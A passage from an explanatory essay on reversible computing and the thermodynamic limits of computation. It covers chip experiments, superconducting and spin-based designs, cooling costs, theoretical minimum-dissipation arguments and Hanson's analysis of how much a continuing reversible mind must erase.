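Vaire tested the chip in 2025. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, Earley reported a recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, on a chip that handles data at 500 MHz. The factor is the power lost with a conventional square-wave driver, which switches the voltage abruptly, divided by the power lost with the resonator. The adder therefore saved 29% of the energy, and the capacitor array, which performs no logic, saved 44%. Science News gives a saving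 of about 30% over a regular chip doing the same computation, which is probably the adder result.

These savings are smaller than Vaire had expected. Before the chip arrived, the company predicted from simulations that the resonator would recycle half the energy (Clarke, *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune that Vaire's early tests of components suggested a similar figure. Earley told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The second chip was meant to focus on logic and compete with ordinary chips on power, performance and area. Ice River is therefore good evidence that a resonator and reversible logic can save energy together on one chip, but weaker evidence that they can beat the best conventional design.

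Vaire's long-term goal is an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the energy efficiency of existing technology, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Slowing Ice River down could not achieve this. Even if all of the adder's remaining loss fell in proportion to speed, the chip would have to run about 2,800 times slower, at under 200,000 cycles a second, and leakage would become the main loss long before then. Vaire needs better resonators, less leaky transistors and logic with smaller fixed losses. Even after a 4,000-fold gain, each switch would still use about 250 times the Landauer limit.

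Engineers outside Vaire are impressed but cautious. DeBenedictis, who runs the company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because it is slow and compensating with more chips is expensive.

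### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits are built from metals that lose all resistance to a steady current below a certain temperature. They usually run at about 4 K, where kT ln 2 is only 3.8 × 10⁻²³ J. They store bits as small circulating currents or the accompanying magnetic flux, and switch using Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors.

In one experiment, a ring of these junctions moved bits at up to about 1.4 billion shifts a second, losing less than kT ln 2 per shift. Landauer's principle allows this because moving a bit does not destroy it. A second ring, which included components designed for reversible computing, lost about 16 times kT ln 2 per shift. The first ring only moved bits, while a computer also has to combine them.

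Energy loss is harder to measure in logic. The most developed superconducting design for low-energy logic is the adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP), which slowly changes one energy valley into two and lets an input current tip the bit into one of them. Engineers have built a small 4-bit processor from AQFPs. Slides from MIT on *Zeptojoule Computing* give a simulated loss of 0.58 × 10⁻²¹ J per switch, or about 15 times kT ln 2 at 4 K. The measurement they report puts the loss at no more than 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ J, a limit ten million times the simulated value, so it does little to confirm the simulation.

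*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) reports a more sensitive measurement. The bit is a vortex, a tiny whirl of current that carries magnetic flux through a niobium film. The vortex can rest in either of two nearby spots, which serve as 0 and 1. An alternating current pushed it back and forth while a magnetic sensor on a fine tip tracked its position. The further the vortex lagged behind the push, the more work the push did on it, so the experimenters could calculate the work from the motion without detecting the heat. At one pair of spots, the work for a full cycle was as low as four times the Landauer limit at 4.2 K.

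The steady alternating push could not erase the bit, which would need a different sequence of forces. Fridman and colleagues estimate from numerical analysis that an erasure would take less than ten times the Landauer limit. Their device is a memory bit and does no logic.

### Proposals from 2026

Three recent designs aim to do logic with very little energy, but their energy figures come from calculations and simulations.

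In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes storing each bit in the spin of a single charge carrier held in germanium. A spin behaves like a tiny magnet that can point up or down. Three spins sit in a row, and voltage pulses make the middle one hop between two positions where its natural direction differs. Its neighbours affect how fast it turns, and Loss times the hops so that it flips only if both neighbours are in one particular state, which is a form of the Toffoli gate. The bits start and finish as ordinary 0s and 1s, so the machine is not a quantum computer in the usual sense.

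The insulating material around the electrodes dissipates the most energy, absorbing a little at each pulse. Using assumed values for an existing device, Loss calculates that each gate dissipates about 125 times kT ln 2 at 4 K. With smaller electrodes, better materials and lower voltages, he expects between 0.1 and 0.7 times kT ln 2. Dissipating less than kT ln 2 would not violate Landauer's principle, because the gate erases no information. Other groups have shown that spins can hop reliably and that related three-spin gates work, but nobody has demonstrated this version.

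Errors could use up much of the saving. In Loss's main simulation, a gate takes 172 nanoseconds and goes wrong up to 0.5% of the time. One simple remedy he considers, repeated majority voting among copies, multiplies the energy by 81, which raises the figure of 125 to about 10,000.

Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated a superconducting NAND gate made from two coupled flux parametrons. They treat the state of the circuit as a ball rolling in a landscape with four valleys, one for each combination of two bits. In a conventional design, the ball has to settle in a valley after each stage, which takes time and releases heat. Their gate uses the ball's momentum to carry some states across to new valleys while others merge. In the simulation, it was faster and more accurate than a design without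 momentum and used no extra energy.

The NAND gate loses information, so it must use a minimum amount of energy, which Tang and colleagues put at 0.347 kT. The simulated gates typically used ten to a hundred times as much. Even so, losing information would take far less energy in this circuit than in adiabatic silicon, where it incurs a full switching loss.

DeBenedictis himself proposes using kinetic inductors in the power supply. These are strips of superconducting film that store energy in the motion of their charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. They store more energy in a small area and avoid the resistance of ordinary metal. He calculates that a single layer of film could supply a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 K. Converting a high-end AI processor such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers. If the idea works, its first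 use will probably be in machines that already have to be cold.

### The cost of keeping cold

A device at 4 K has a Landauer limit 75 times lower than one at 300 K. On Earth, though, a refrigerator has to pump its heat up to room temperature. Removing heat Q from a device at temperature T₁ takes away entropy Q/T₁. By the second law, the refrigerator must release at least as much entropy into the room at temperature T₂, which means releasing heat of at least Q × T₂/T₁. The difference is the work it needs:

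W ≥ Q (T₂/T₁ − 1).

A refrigerator needs at least 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to 300 K. Adding the original joule makes 75, which exactly cancels the 75-fold reduction in the Landauer limit at 4 K. A perfect erasure at 4 K with a perfect refrigerator therefore takes the same total energy as one at room temperature.

Real refrigerators are worse. Loss assumes one that uses about 330 joules to remove each joule at 4 K, some four and a half times the minimum. The following table applies this figure to the cold devices:

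| Device and operation | Evidence | Loss at the device, in kT ln 2 at its own temperature | Total with refrigeration, in kT ln 2 at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex memory, one cycle (Fridman and colleagues) | Measured | 4 | about 19 |
| AQFP, one switch (*Zeptojoule Computing*) | Simulated | 15 | about 70 |
| Spin gate, existing device values (Loss) | Calculated | 125 | about 560 |
| Spin gate, improved design (Loss) | Calculated | 0.1 to 0.7 | about 0.4 to 3 |
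| Ordinary silicon at 300 K, one switch (Thornton) | Typical value | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The totals leave out error correction and the electronics that drive the devices. They are still far below the figure for ordinary silicon because the cold devices work differently. Cooling an ordinary chip would achieve much less. DeBenedictis expects that low temperatures would allow a supply of 0.4 volts instead of 1 volt, which cuts CV² by a factor of about six. At 4 K, even a perfect refrigerator would multiply the energy by 75, so the chip would use 12 times as much in total. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the factor would be only 3.9, and the same drop in voltage would save a modest amount of energy.

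Loss points out that a computer in deep space could avoid most of the work of pumping its heat to a higher temperature by radiating it directly to the sky at 2.7 K. It would then benefit from the lower Landauer limit, and could gain still more as the universe cools.

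## Is there a lowest energy cost for a reversible step?

The resistive loss in an adiabatic circuit falls in proportion to the circuit's speed, but machines not built from wires and transistors might do better or worse. Physicists have defended three general answers. One is that every step dissipates some fixed minimum of energy, however slowly it happens. Another is that the minimum depends on speed and falls towards zero as the machine slows. The most hopeful is that there is no minimum, so a good enough machine could compute quickly and dissipate nothing.

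### The billiard-ball computer

Fredkin and Toffoli, who devised the standard reversible gates, also designed a computer that would need no energy to keep going. As Bennett describes it, the operator fires a row of hard balls from a starting line, all at the same speed. A ball stands for 1 and a gap for 0. The balls bounce off fixed mirrors and off each other, so the presence of one ball changes the path of another, and these collisions act as logic gates. The balls cross a finish line in a pattern that gives the answer. If every bounce is perfectly elastic, the balls finish with all their original energy.

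Bennett's objection is that the balls won't stay on course. The balls are round, so a small error in a ball's position or direction roughly doubles at each collision. Quantum uncertainty alone gives a real billiard ball an error of about one part in 10¹⁵, and fifty doublings multiply that error by about 10¹⁵, so the paths become unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even perfectly aimed balls that obeyed only classical physics would go off course within a few hundred collisions, because turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars slightly changes the pull of gravity on the balls.

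Square balls that always stayed parallel to the walls would not amplify errors in this way, but there are no square atoms, and a larger square object would turn some of its motion into heat at every bounce. Another option is to correct the balls' paths every few collisions. This would dissipate energy, though Bennett thought it might take far less per step than the balls' kinetic energy. The billiard-ball computer shows that the laws of mechanics do not themselves require a computer to dissipate energy, but it can avoid dissipation only if there is no noise at all.

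### The Brownian computer

Bennett's own design, a Brownian computer, uses the noise. The random jostling of molecules moves its parts, which interlock so that they can move only along the path of the computation. The machine steps backwards almost as often as forwards, but a weak driving force makes it drift slowly, on average, towards the answer.

Living cells contain something similar in RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies a gene from DNA into RNA one chemical letter at a time. It can also run in reverse and remove the letter it has just added. In bacteria it adds about 30 letters a second and dissipates about 20 kT per letter, at the low end of the 20 to 100 kT that Bennett gives for the cell's copying machinery in general.

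If the driving force dissipates an energy ε per step, the enzyme takes e^(ε/kT) forward steps for each backward one. A chemist can reduce ε by supplying the raw materials at close to their equilibrium concentrations. With a 10% excess, the enzyme takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back and dissipates about 0.1 kT per net letter copied. When ε is small, the copying speed is proportional to ε, so dissipation reaches zero only when copying stops.

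Backward steps are not mistakes, because the enzyme later repeats them. But every step in either direction carries a small risk of a real copying error, so an enzyme that wanders more makes more errors. The following table assumes one error in 10,000 steps:

| Dissipation per letter gained | Forward steps per 100 backward steps | Total steps per letter gained | Errors per 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
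| 20 kT | about 50 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 1 kT | 272 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 kT | 111 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 kT | 101 | 200 | 200 |

Bennett does not regard this as a fundamental limit, because the risk per step depends on the chemistry. A lower temperature would reduce the risk, as would a larger enzyme that gripped the correct letter more selectively. Cells also remove wrong letters with a second reaction, which dissipates more energy.

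Bennett imagined a general-purpose computer built on the same principle, with one enzyme for each rule of a Turing machine. It would have to be logically reversible, because a machine drifting backwards can take the wrong branch where two paths of a computation merge. If there are many merges, it keeps wandering into wrong branches unless the driving force supplies about kT ln 2 of energy at each merge.

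### Arguments for a fixed minimum

Von Neumann gave an early version of the fixed minimum, kT ln 2 for every elementary act. Bennett reports another from the physicist Léon Brillouin, who analysed the use of light to detect holes in a punched tape. Brillouin concluded that a reading with error probability η must dissipate about kT ln(1/η), or 6.9 kT for one error in a thousand. More recently, Norton gave a minimum of 3k of entropy for every step that must reliably finish.

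The Brownian computer avoids this because only its last step has to succeed reliably, so that the machine stays at the answer once it arrives. Bennett calculates that this requires dissipating an extra kT ln(kT/ε) + kT ln(1/η) once, where η is now the chance of finding the machine somewhere else. For a computation of a million steps driven at 0.01 kT per step, a 95% chance of finding the machine at the answer requires an extra 7.6 kT, while the steps themselves dissipate 10,000 kT. If each step had to be reliable by Norton's standard, they would dissipate about 3 million kT.

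Norton's argument is stronger against a clocked machine, which has to complete each step before it starts the next. But a single clock can advance millions of gates together, and his 3k would then apply once per tick, so each gate's share would be negligible.

Another possible reason for a fixed minimum is that matter exchanges heat in packets, typically of about kT. Bennett answers that a machine can emit a packet of 1.00 kT and absorb one of 0.99 kT, for a net loss of 0.01 kT. Pidaparthi and Lent (2018), in *Exponentially Adiabatic Switching in Quantum-Dot Cellular Automata*, cite measurements on bits stored as electric charge, in which switching a bit with an energy of 100 kT dissipated less than 0.01 kT. These measurements rule out a fixed minimum of kT ln 2 in the device itself, although Norton would also count the energy dissipated by the apparatus that drives it.

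### The energy needed to correct errors

A reversible machine preserves all its information, including the errors that noise introduces. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, analysed circuits in which noise flips each bit with probability p at every time step. Each round of noise multiplies the circuit's information about its input by at most (1 − 2p)², and reversible gates cannot restore what is lost. If p is 1%, a billion-bit memory retains less than a hundred-millionth of a bit of information about its input after 1,000 steps. Taati (2021), in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, proved a similar result for grids of cells that all update by the same local rule.

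A machine with a supply of fresh blank bits can avoid the limit found by Aharonov and colleagues by moving its errors into them. It must then erase or replace those bits, which releases at least the Landauer minimum of heat for each error, as *Ultimate physical limits to computation* points out.

In practice, the machine also has to find the errors, using gates that themselves make errors. In *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic*, Boykin and Roychowdhury designed a reversible circuit that stores each bit as three copies and repeatedly takes a majority vote. For more protection, it can store each copy as three more copies. The method works if gates fail less than about once in 108 operations and setting bits to blank is much more reliable than that.

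The energy needed for correction depends heavily on how often the gates fail. If a gate fails once in a million operations, one layer of copies reduces this to about once in ten billion and, by Boykin and Roychowdhury's formulas, creates at most 0.0005 bits of entropy per corrected gate. Gates that fail once in a thousand operations need two layers to reach about one failure in 800,000, and the formulas then give between 0.02 and 6 bits. An irreversible NAND gate can create as little as 1.5 bits, so the less reliable gates might save no energy.

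Errors also limit how much energy a machine can save by running more slowly. If noise causes errors at a steady rate, a step that takes ten times as long has ten times as many errors. As with leakage in a transistor, each machine therefore has a best speed, and only better protection from noise can lower that speed. This protection need not use energy continuously. Bennett notes that energy barriers of about 100 kT, the strength of ordinary chemical bonds, keep DNA from rearranging itself at random.

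### Earley's proof

Hannah Earley, later a co-founder of Vaire, looked for a minimum energy cost that would apply to every kind of reversible machine. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) assumes that the machine is in contact with surroundings that quickly lose any usable trace of what it has done. A machine that runs for a long time cannot let entropy build up inside it, so it must check itself for errors regularly and pass their entropy to the surroundings.

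The proof then asks how much entropy builds up between checks:

1. Noise acts on each part of the machine separately, so the chance of an error is proportional to the number of parts.
2. An error can leave the machine in any of its possible states. The uncertainty this creates is also proportional to the number of parts, because each extra bit doubles the number of states. The expected entropy is therefore proportional to the square of the number of parts.
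3. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to another. More operations per second therefore require more parts, in direct proportion, and the entropy created each second grows as the square of the computing rate.
4. If contact with the surroundings is weak, the chance of an error grows as the square of the time since the last check. Frequent checks then suppress errors, an effect known as the quantum Zeno effect. The machine's energy limits how often it can check.

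For R operations and Z checks a second, the result is

entropy created per second ≥ ηR²/Z,

where η depends on the hardware and is proportional to the square of the temperature that describes the noise. Dividing by R gives at least ηR/Z for each operation. A machine that halves its computing rate but checks itself just as often can halve the entropy it creates per operation.

When contact with the surroundings is stronger, the chance of an error grows in proportion to time, and checking more often no longer helps. The number of separately corrected parts then replaces Z in the formula, but the minimum energy per operation is still proportional to the rate.

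The second step is pessimistic because it assumes that noise scrambles the whole machine, when it usually flips one bit. But Earley shows that the formula keeps the same form if the machine consists of many small parts that each correct their own errors, so the result does not seem to depend on this assumption.

Bennett's Brownian computer, a simple chemical system, can reach the minimum scaling. Each forward step of the computation converts a charged fuel molecule into a spent one, and each backward step does the reverse. If 51% of the fuel is charged and 49% is spent, each net forward step creates about 0.04k of entropy. With 50.5% charged, the computation runs at half the speed and creates half as much entropy per step. Earley's proof shows that no other machine in contact with its surroundings can improve on this scaling.

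### Surface and volume

The same result limits how fast a large computer can run. The number of parts a sphere of radius r can hold grows as r³, but its heat has to leave through the surface, which grows only as r². An irreversible machine releases at least a fixed amount of heat per operation, so the number of operations it can perform per second also grows only as r², and most of the interior has to stay idle.

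In a reversible machine, the heat per operation is proportional to f, the number of operations each part performs per second. The number of parts grows as r³, so the total heat per second is proportional to r³f². The surface can release heat only in proportion to r², so f must fall as 1/√r. The total number of operations per second is then proportional to r³/√r, or r^(5/2).

Relative to a machine of radius 1, the figures are:

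| Radius | Irreversible: operations per second | Reversible: operations per second | Speed of each reversible part | Heat per reversible operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10 billion | 1/100 | 1/100 |

Michael Frank had already found this scaling for adiabatic machines. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, argues that it is the best possible, but that some reversible machines fall short of it. A ballistic machine that cannot check itself often enough to benefit from the Zeno effect makes errors at a steady rate, and its performance scales only as r², no better than an irreversible machine's. At astronomical sizes, a machine must also spread out to avoid collapsing into a black hole, and the advantage of reversibility disappears at roughly the size of the visible universe.

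### Does running slower always help?

Levitin and Toffoli's *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing* had earlier derived a similar rule from the quantum speed limit. A two-state system needs an average energy of at least hR/4 to take R steps a second, where h is Planck's constant. If a fraction ε of the steps go wrong, at least ½εhR of energy per step turns into heat inside the system. Doubling the speed doubles the heat per step and quadruples the heat per second. At a billion steps a second with one error in a thousand, the minimum heat is 3.3 × 10⁻²⁸ J per step, about a ten-millionth of the Landauer limit at room temperature.

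To keep running, however, the machine must also pass the entropy of its errors to its surroundings, and Levitin and Toffoli note that this usually takes more heat. One error in a thousand steps requires at least 0.008 kT of heat per step at any speed. Slowing down therefore reduces this heat only if it also makes errors rarer. Earley criticizes Levitin and Toffoli for holding the error rate fixed, whereas in her own proof she works out how errors depend on the speed.

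Pidaparthi and Lent found that energy loss can fall much faster as switching slows. They simulated an electron that moves between two sites in a molecule, with the left site standing for 0 and the right for 1. The energy of the left site rises steadily until the electron moves to the right. If the change is too quick, some energy stays in the system and later becomes heat. When the switch took about 0.1 picoseconds, this leftover energy was about 13 kT at room temperature. When it took ten times as long, the leftover energy was less than a millionth of kT. Slowing an adiabatic circuit tenfold would reduce its resistive loss only tenfold.

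The leftover energy falls exponentially as the switching time increases, and Pidaparthi and Lent conclude that it has no fundamental lower limit. In *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), Frank and his co-authors infer from this result that there is apparently no fundamental minimum for the energy dissipated multiplied by the time taken, and they expect many other quantum systems to behave in the same way. Earley's formula, by contrast, gives a minimum for this product.

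The two results are compatible, because the simulated molecule was completely isolated. A follow-up by Pidaparthi and Lent, *Energy dissipation during two-state switching for quantum-dot cellular automata* (2021), put the system in contact with a source of heat. Fast switching still showed the exponential saving. With slower switching, dissipation first rose, because the surroundings had time to interfere, then fell only in inverse proportion to the switching time, as in an ordinary circuit. Earley thinks the exponential effect could be useful only in a narrow range of conditions, if at all.

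Isolation is also hard to combine with a stable memory. According to *Energy Dissipation in Molecular Quantum-Dot Cellular Automata (QCA) Switching*, a dissertation from Lent's group, the atoms around an electron shift in response to it. This helps hold the bit in place but increases the dissipation when the bit switches. None of these simulations includes the energy lost in the electrodes that supply the clock signal.

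### Clocks and accuracy

Wolpert and colleagues describe a further source of waste in clocked machines. A clock repeats the same physical cycle whatever the data, and a cycle that is ideal for one mix of data wastes energy on another. For example, if Myrvold's partition is set for a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten, but the bits are half 0s and half 1s, each erasure dissipates an extra 0.51 kT. This waste occurs because erasure merges states. A logically reversible step merges none, so a mismatch between the cycle and the data need not raise its minimum dissipation.

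In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on dissipated energy that takes accuracy into account. They study machines that let noisy parts settle into a pattern and then measure it repeatedly to get an answer. Preparing the pattern dissipates at least a constant divided by the preparation time, so the dissipation can vanish only if the preparation is infinitely slow. The error in the answer falls as the measuring time increases. If the total time is fixed, raising the share spent on measurement from half to nine-tenths cuts the squared error by 44% but multiplies the minimum dissipated energy by five.

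This limit also depends on the hardware. With forces ten times as strong, the machine can prepare an equivalent pattern in a tenth of the time with no extra dissipation. The result concerns systems in which friction dominates the motion, so it does not apply directly to reversible logic, but the energy falls with time in the same way as in Earley's proof.

Of the three answers, only a minimum that depends on speed holds up. The Brownian computer is a counterexample to any fixed minimum per step, and computing quickly without dissipation would require perfect isolation from noise. The speed-dependent minimum is lower for a colder or better-protected machine, whereas the kT ln 2 minimum for erasure applies to all machines. Any machine that has to finish by a deadline dissipates some energy. A civilisation with little energy but plenty of time could reduce the energy per reversible step as far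 as it liked by running more slowly, provided that it could also keep making errors rarer.

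## What a continuing mind must still erase

Bennett's three-stage method suits a program that takes one input, returns one answer and stops. But a mind keeps taking in new information, acting on it and talking to others, usually with limited memory. In *Reversible Agents* (1992), the economist Robin Hanson asked how much such an agent would have to erase even on very good reversible hardware. He called his survey preliminary, and it relies more on argument than on proof, but later work supports its main points.

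### A robot in a maze

Hanson imagines a robot in a maze on a square grid. Grooves in the floor let the robot reversibly move one square or make a quarter turn, and four rods test for walls around it, recording one bit per test. The robot is looking for food, which is blank tape that it can fill with garbage.

If the walls never move and the robot is sure to find food, the search need not use up any negentropy. The robot records every measurement on the way. After eating, it retraces its path and undoes each measurement where it made it, much as a program uncomputes its record. When it gets back to the start, it has eaten but no longer remembers where the food was.

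Remembering where the food was in the maze uses up blank memory. If it was equally likely to be in any of 1,024 squares, storing the exact square takes ten bits, while storing only which quarter of the maze it was in takes two.

Achieving some goals also takes energy that can't be recovered without undoing the result. If a bridge has lower entropy than its raw materials, the builder has to use energy to make up the difference, and could recover that energy only by taking the bridge apart. The builder can still take down the scaffolding and recover the energy that went into it.

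### A world that changes

Suppose the walls sometimes move suddenly. If the robot turns back and finds its path blocked, it cannot undo the measurements it made along that path. Its memory now describes a passage that no longer exists, and the robot must either keep this record or erase it.

Under Hanson's rule, an agent must spend energy to erase whatever its record contains that it could not work out from what it now knows and observes. Suppose a robot has recorded whether a doorway is open. The doorway is open half the time and has a 10% chance of having changed when the robot returns. By looking at it now, the robot can guess the old state correctly nine times out of ten, but it must still spend energy to erase the 0.47 bits it cannot infer. That amount would be zero if the doorway never changed, and a full bit if its old and new states were unrelated.

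*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) proved a similar rule for systems that respond to a random signal without influencing it. When the signal changes, the system dissipates, on average, kT ln 2 for each bit by which its information about the signal's current value exceeds its information about the next value. A perfect record of the doorway holds one bit about its current state and 0.53 bits about the next, so the difference is again 0.47 bits.

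An agent that has to respond at once can have to give off extra heat. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (Thompson, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bob repeatedly asks Alice one of two yes-or-no questions, chosen at random each time. Alice must repeat her last answer if he repeats his last question, and answer at random if he switches. She therefore has to remember the last question and her last answer, which takes two bits, but these contain only half a bit of information about the next exchange. The other 1.5 bits add at least 1.5 kT ln 2 of heat per question.

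If Alice could collect a long list of questions before answering any, this extra heat per question would fall towards zero. A quantum memory would reduce it to 0.5 kT ln 2, because it could store the four possible records in overlapping states. An ordinary mind in conversation can't collect the questions first, and it has no quantum memory.

Remembering everything that helps with prediction can be inefficient. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much useful energy agents can extract from their surroundings when their actions affect what they observe next. Agents that predicted as well as possible were generally inefficient, and the most efficient ones had to balance prediction against forgetting.

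To cope with a changing world, Hanson proposes summarising observations quickly. When the robot reaches a dead end, it can undo its measurements as it backs out, before the walls move, and keep only a note that the path leads nowhere. If every path from a junction is a dead end, one note about the junction can replace the notes about each path. The notes contain fewer bits than the measurements and may stay true for longer.

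A slower robot loses less energy to friction at each step, but the maze changes more before the robot can undo its measurements. A mind watching the outside world therefore cannot keep saving energy by slowing down further.

### Three sources of waste

An agent that runs an ordinary program forever in finite memory has to erase something even if it never observes the world. Hanson adapted Bennett's method of repeatedly dividing a computation into smaller segments, with k parts at each of n levels. Half of the agent's processors compute forwards while the other half clear up earlier work. After every kⁿ cycles, which Hanson calls a grand period, the agent compresses one old copy of its state by removing whatever it can work out from later copies, then erases what remains.

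If one copy of the state takes S bits, the agent wastes bits in three ways. The last column of the table assumes a state of a billion bits, with k = 4 and n = 5, so a grand period lasts 1,024 cycles:

| Source of waste | Bits per cycle | What the symbols mean | Assumed values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction in the hardware | 2neS | e is the fraction of S that each processor wastes per cycle | e = 0.00005 | 500,000 |
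| Finite memory | qS/kⁿ | q is the fraction of the old copy left after compression | q = 0.5 | 490,000 |
| Observation | cfS | fS is the number of bits of observations stored per cycle, and c is the fraction that go out of date within a grand period | f = 0.01, c = 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

Hanson expected observation to be the largest of the three, because engineers can do less to reduce it. Slower hardware reduces friction, and more memory allows a longer grand period, which means the agent erases old copies less often. But a longer grand period also gives the world more time to change, which raises c. To keep observation waste in the example at the level of the other two, the agent could store at most about 5 million bits of observations per cycle, or half a percent of its state.

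The agent must also store its observations for a whole grand period, because it needs them to reverse the computations that used them. In the example, they occupy about 10 billion bits, compared with 20 billion for the copies of the agent's state. With a sixth level of division, the observations would need 41 billion bits and the copies 24 billion.

Hanson warns against taking these formulas too precisely. His conclusion also depends on how much the surroundings change, since an agent in a world that hardly changed would waste little on observation.

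### When erasing saves energy

Hanson did not know whether his scheme for running indefinitely was the best possible. In October 2026, Thumann and Soloveichik found the best schedule for a computation that passes through a single sequence of states, each computed from the one before. They used a version of the pebble game in which every move uses energy. Saving a checkpoint takes 1 unit, and so does removing one reversibly, which still requires the checkpoint before it. The player may also erase any checkpoint except the final one at any time, which takes λ units.

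They proved that the best schedule for a very long computation repeats a single pattern. The machine starts from one checkpoint, computes forward a fixed number of steps and saves the state it reaches as a new checkpoint. It reversibly removes all the checkpoints in between, then erases the one it started from. It repeats the pattern from the new checkpoint.

For a block of B steps, let F be the smallest number of reversible moves needed to reach the end and clear the checkpoints in between. The energy per step is (F + λ)/B, and the best schedule uses the block length that minimizes this. A longer block spreads the erasure energy λ over more steps but takes more moves to clear up.

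Suppose that the machine has room for four checkpoints and that an erasure costs 8 units. One checkpoint has to stay at the start of the block, which leaves three for the work. Three checkpoints can cover at most four steps, using the nine moves of Bennett's strategy. The choices are:

| Steps in a block | Reversible moves | Price of the erasure | Total | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
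| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 4.25 |

With one-step blocks, the machine erases each old checkpoint as soon as the next is ready, which uses 9 units of energy per step. The best schedule uses 4.25. If an erasure used between 1 and 7 units, three-step blocks would be best. If it used less than 1 unit, the machine should erase the old checkpoint after every step.

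Avoiding erasure as far as possible can therefore waste energy. With eight checkpoints, if each erasure takes 5 units of energy, the best block has seven steps and uses about 2.6 units per step. Erasing every checkpoint uses 6 units per step. Thumann and Soloveichik found that the schedule with the fewest erasures can use even more, because it takes so many moves to clear up.

Running the machine more slowly reduces the energy used by reversible moves but not the Landauer minimum for an erasure. Each erasure therefore uses more energy relative to a reversible move, which makes longer blocks worthwhile. With S checkpoints, a block can have at most 2^(S−2) steps, so even an extremely slow machine must erase at least one checkpoint in that many steps.

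Each additional checkpoint halves this minimum. With 12 checkpoints, the machine can run for 1,024 steps between erasures, at about 27 reversible moves per step. A mind with plenty of memory and time can therefore make this kind of waste very small, as Hanson expected. It could reduce the waste further by compressing each old checkpoint before erasing it, unless the contents are completely random, as Thumann and Soloveichik assume.

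### Messages that can go back

Hanson was more optimistic about communication. A message from another agent is like an observation, except that the sender may still have a copy. If so, the receiver can reverse whatever it computed from the message and send the message back, and the sender can use its own copy to cancel the returned one. For example, one agent could send the other a physical tape, which the other later returns.

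This works only if both agents reverse at compatible times. Hanson suggests that they store all the messages they exchange and start their grand periods at about the same time. During a grand period, each agent can use its stored messages to compute forwards and backwards as often as it needs without involving the other. If a message takes longer than a grand period to arrive, one side has to spend the energy to erase it.

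*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies the idea to an imagined economy run by emulations, called ems. They would use much less energy than human brains running at the same speed, and would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. Ems that talked to each other would agree to reverse their messages within a set period. Most ems would be temporary copies made for a short task, often lasting an hour in the copy's experience. Such a copy fits Bennett's three-stage method because it does one job and stops.

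Messages that use little energy may be slow, however. Earley studied large reversible computers in which energy is scarce and each part takes only slightly more steps forward than backward. If 51% of a part's steps go forward and 49% go backward, it gains two steps in every hundred. Two parts can exchange a message only when both are at the right point in their programs at the same moment. A part that arrives early cannot wait, because its state afterwards would not show how long it had waited, so it usually drifts back. The two parts meet at a rate of about 0.02², or 4 in 10,000, which is fifty times slower than they compute.

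Earley's proposed remedy is to let only a few parts communicate at once and give those parts more energy. Hanson's conclusion that communication can use little energy still holds if the parts wait their turn.

### A mind in contact with the world

A mind cannot send light and sound back to the physical world the way it can return a message to a friend. How much it must erase depends on how much it takes in and how much of that it can later infer.

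Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, while people act on only about ten. A fast typist types ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit because English text is largely predictable. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first take in its arrangement at about 12 bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that other researchers dispute the ten-bit figure, and that an older estimate put conscious processing at up to 40 bits a second.

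An emulation that erased all its raw sensory data would erase about a billion bits a second. The brain's power supply would be enough to erase seven trillion times as many. Summarising the data quickly, as Hanson recommends, could reduce the number of bits erased. The eye similarly reduces its signal at least tenfold before it reaches the optic nerve. People choose between actions at a rate of ten bits a second, but that is too low to be a safe estimate of erasure, because a mind may need to retain more than that to have the same experiences.

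These figures cover only the senses and assume that the rest of the mind erases almost nothing. In *Negentropy Overrated?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a game programmer sketched a neural network that might do this. The network divides its state into two halves. At each step it calculates something from the first half and adds the result to the second. To undo the step, it repeats the calculation and subtracts the result. This works even if the calculation loses information, because the first half is unchanged.

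The programmer estimated that such a network would need about four times the usual memory. It would erase only its inputs and outputs. For a being with one-megapixel vision and 10,000 muscles, these are about a hundred million times smaller than a state of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. This sketch assumes that a brain's activity can take the required form.

### A mind that keeps forming memories

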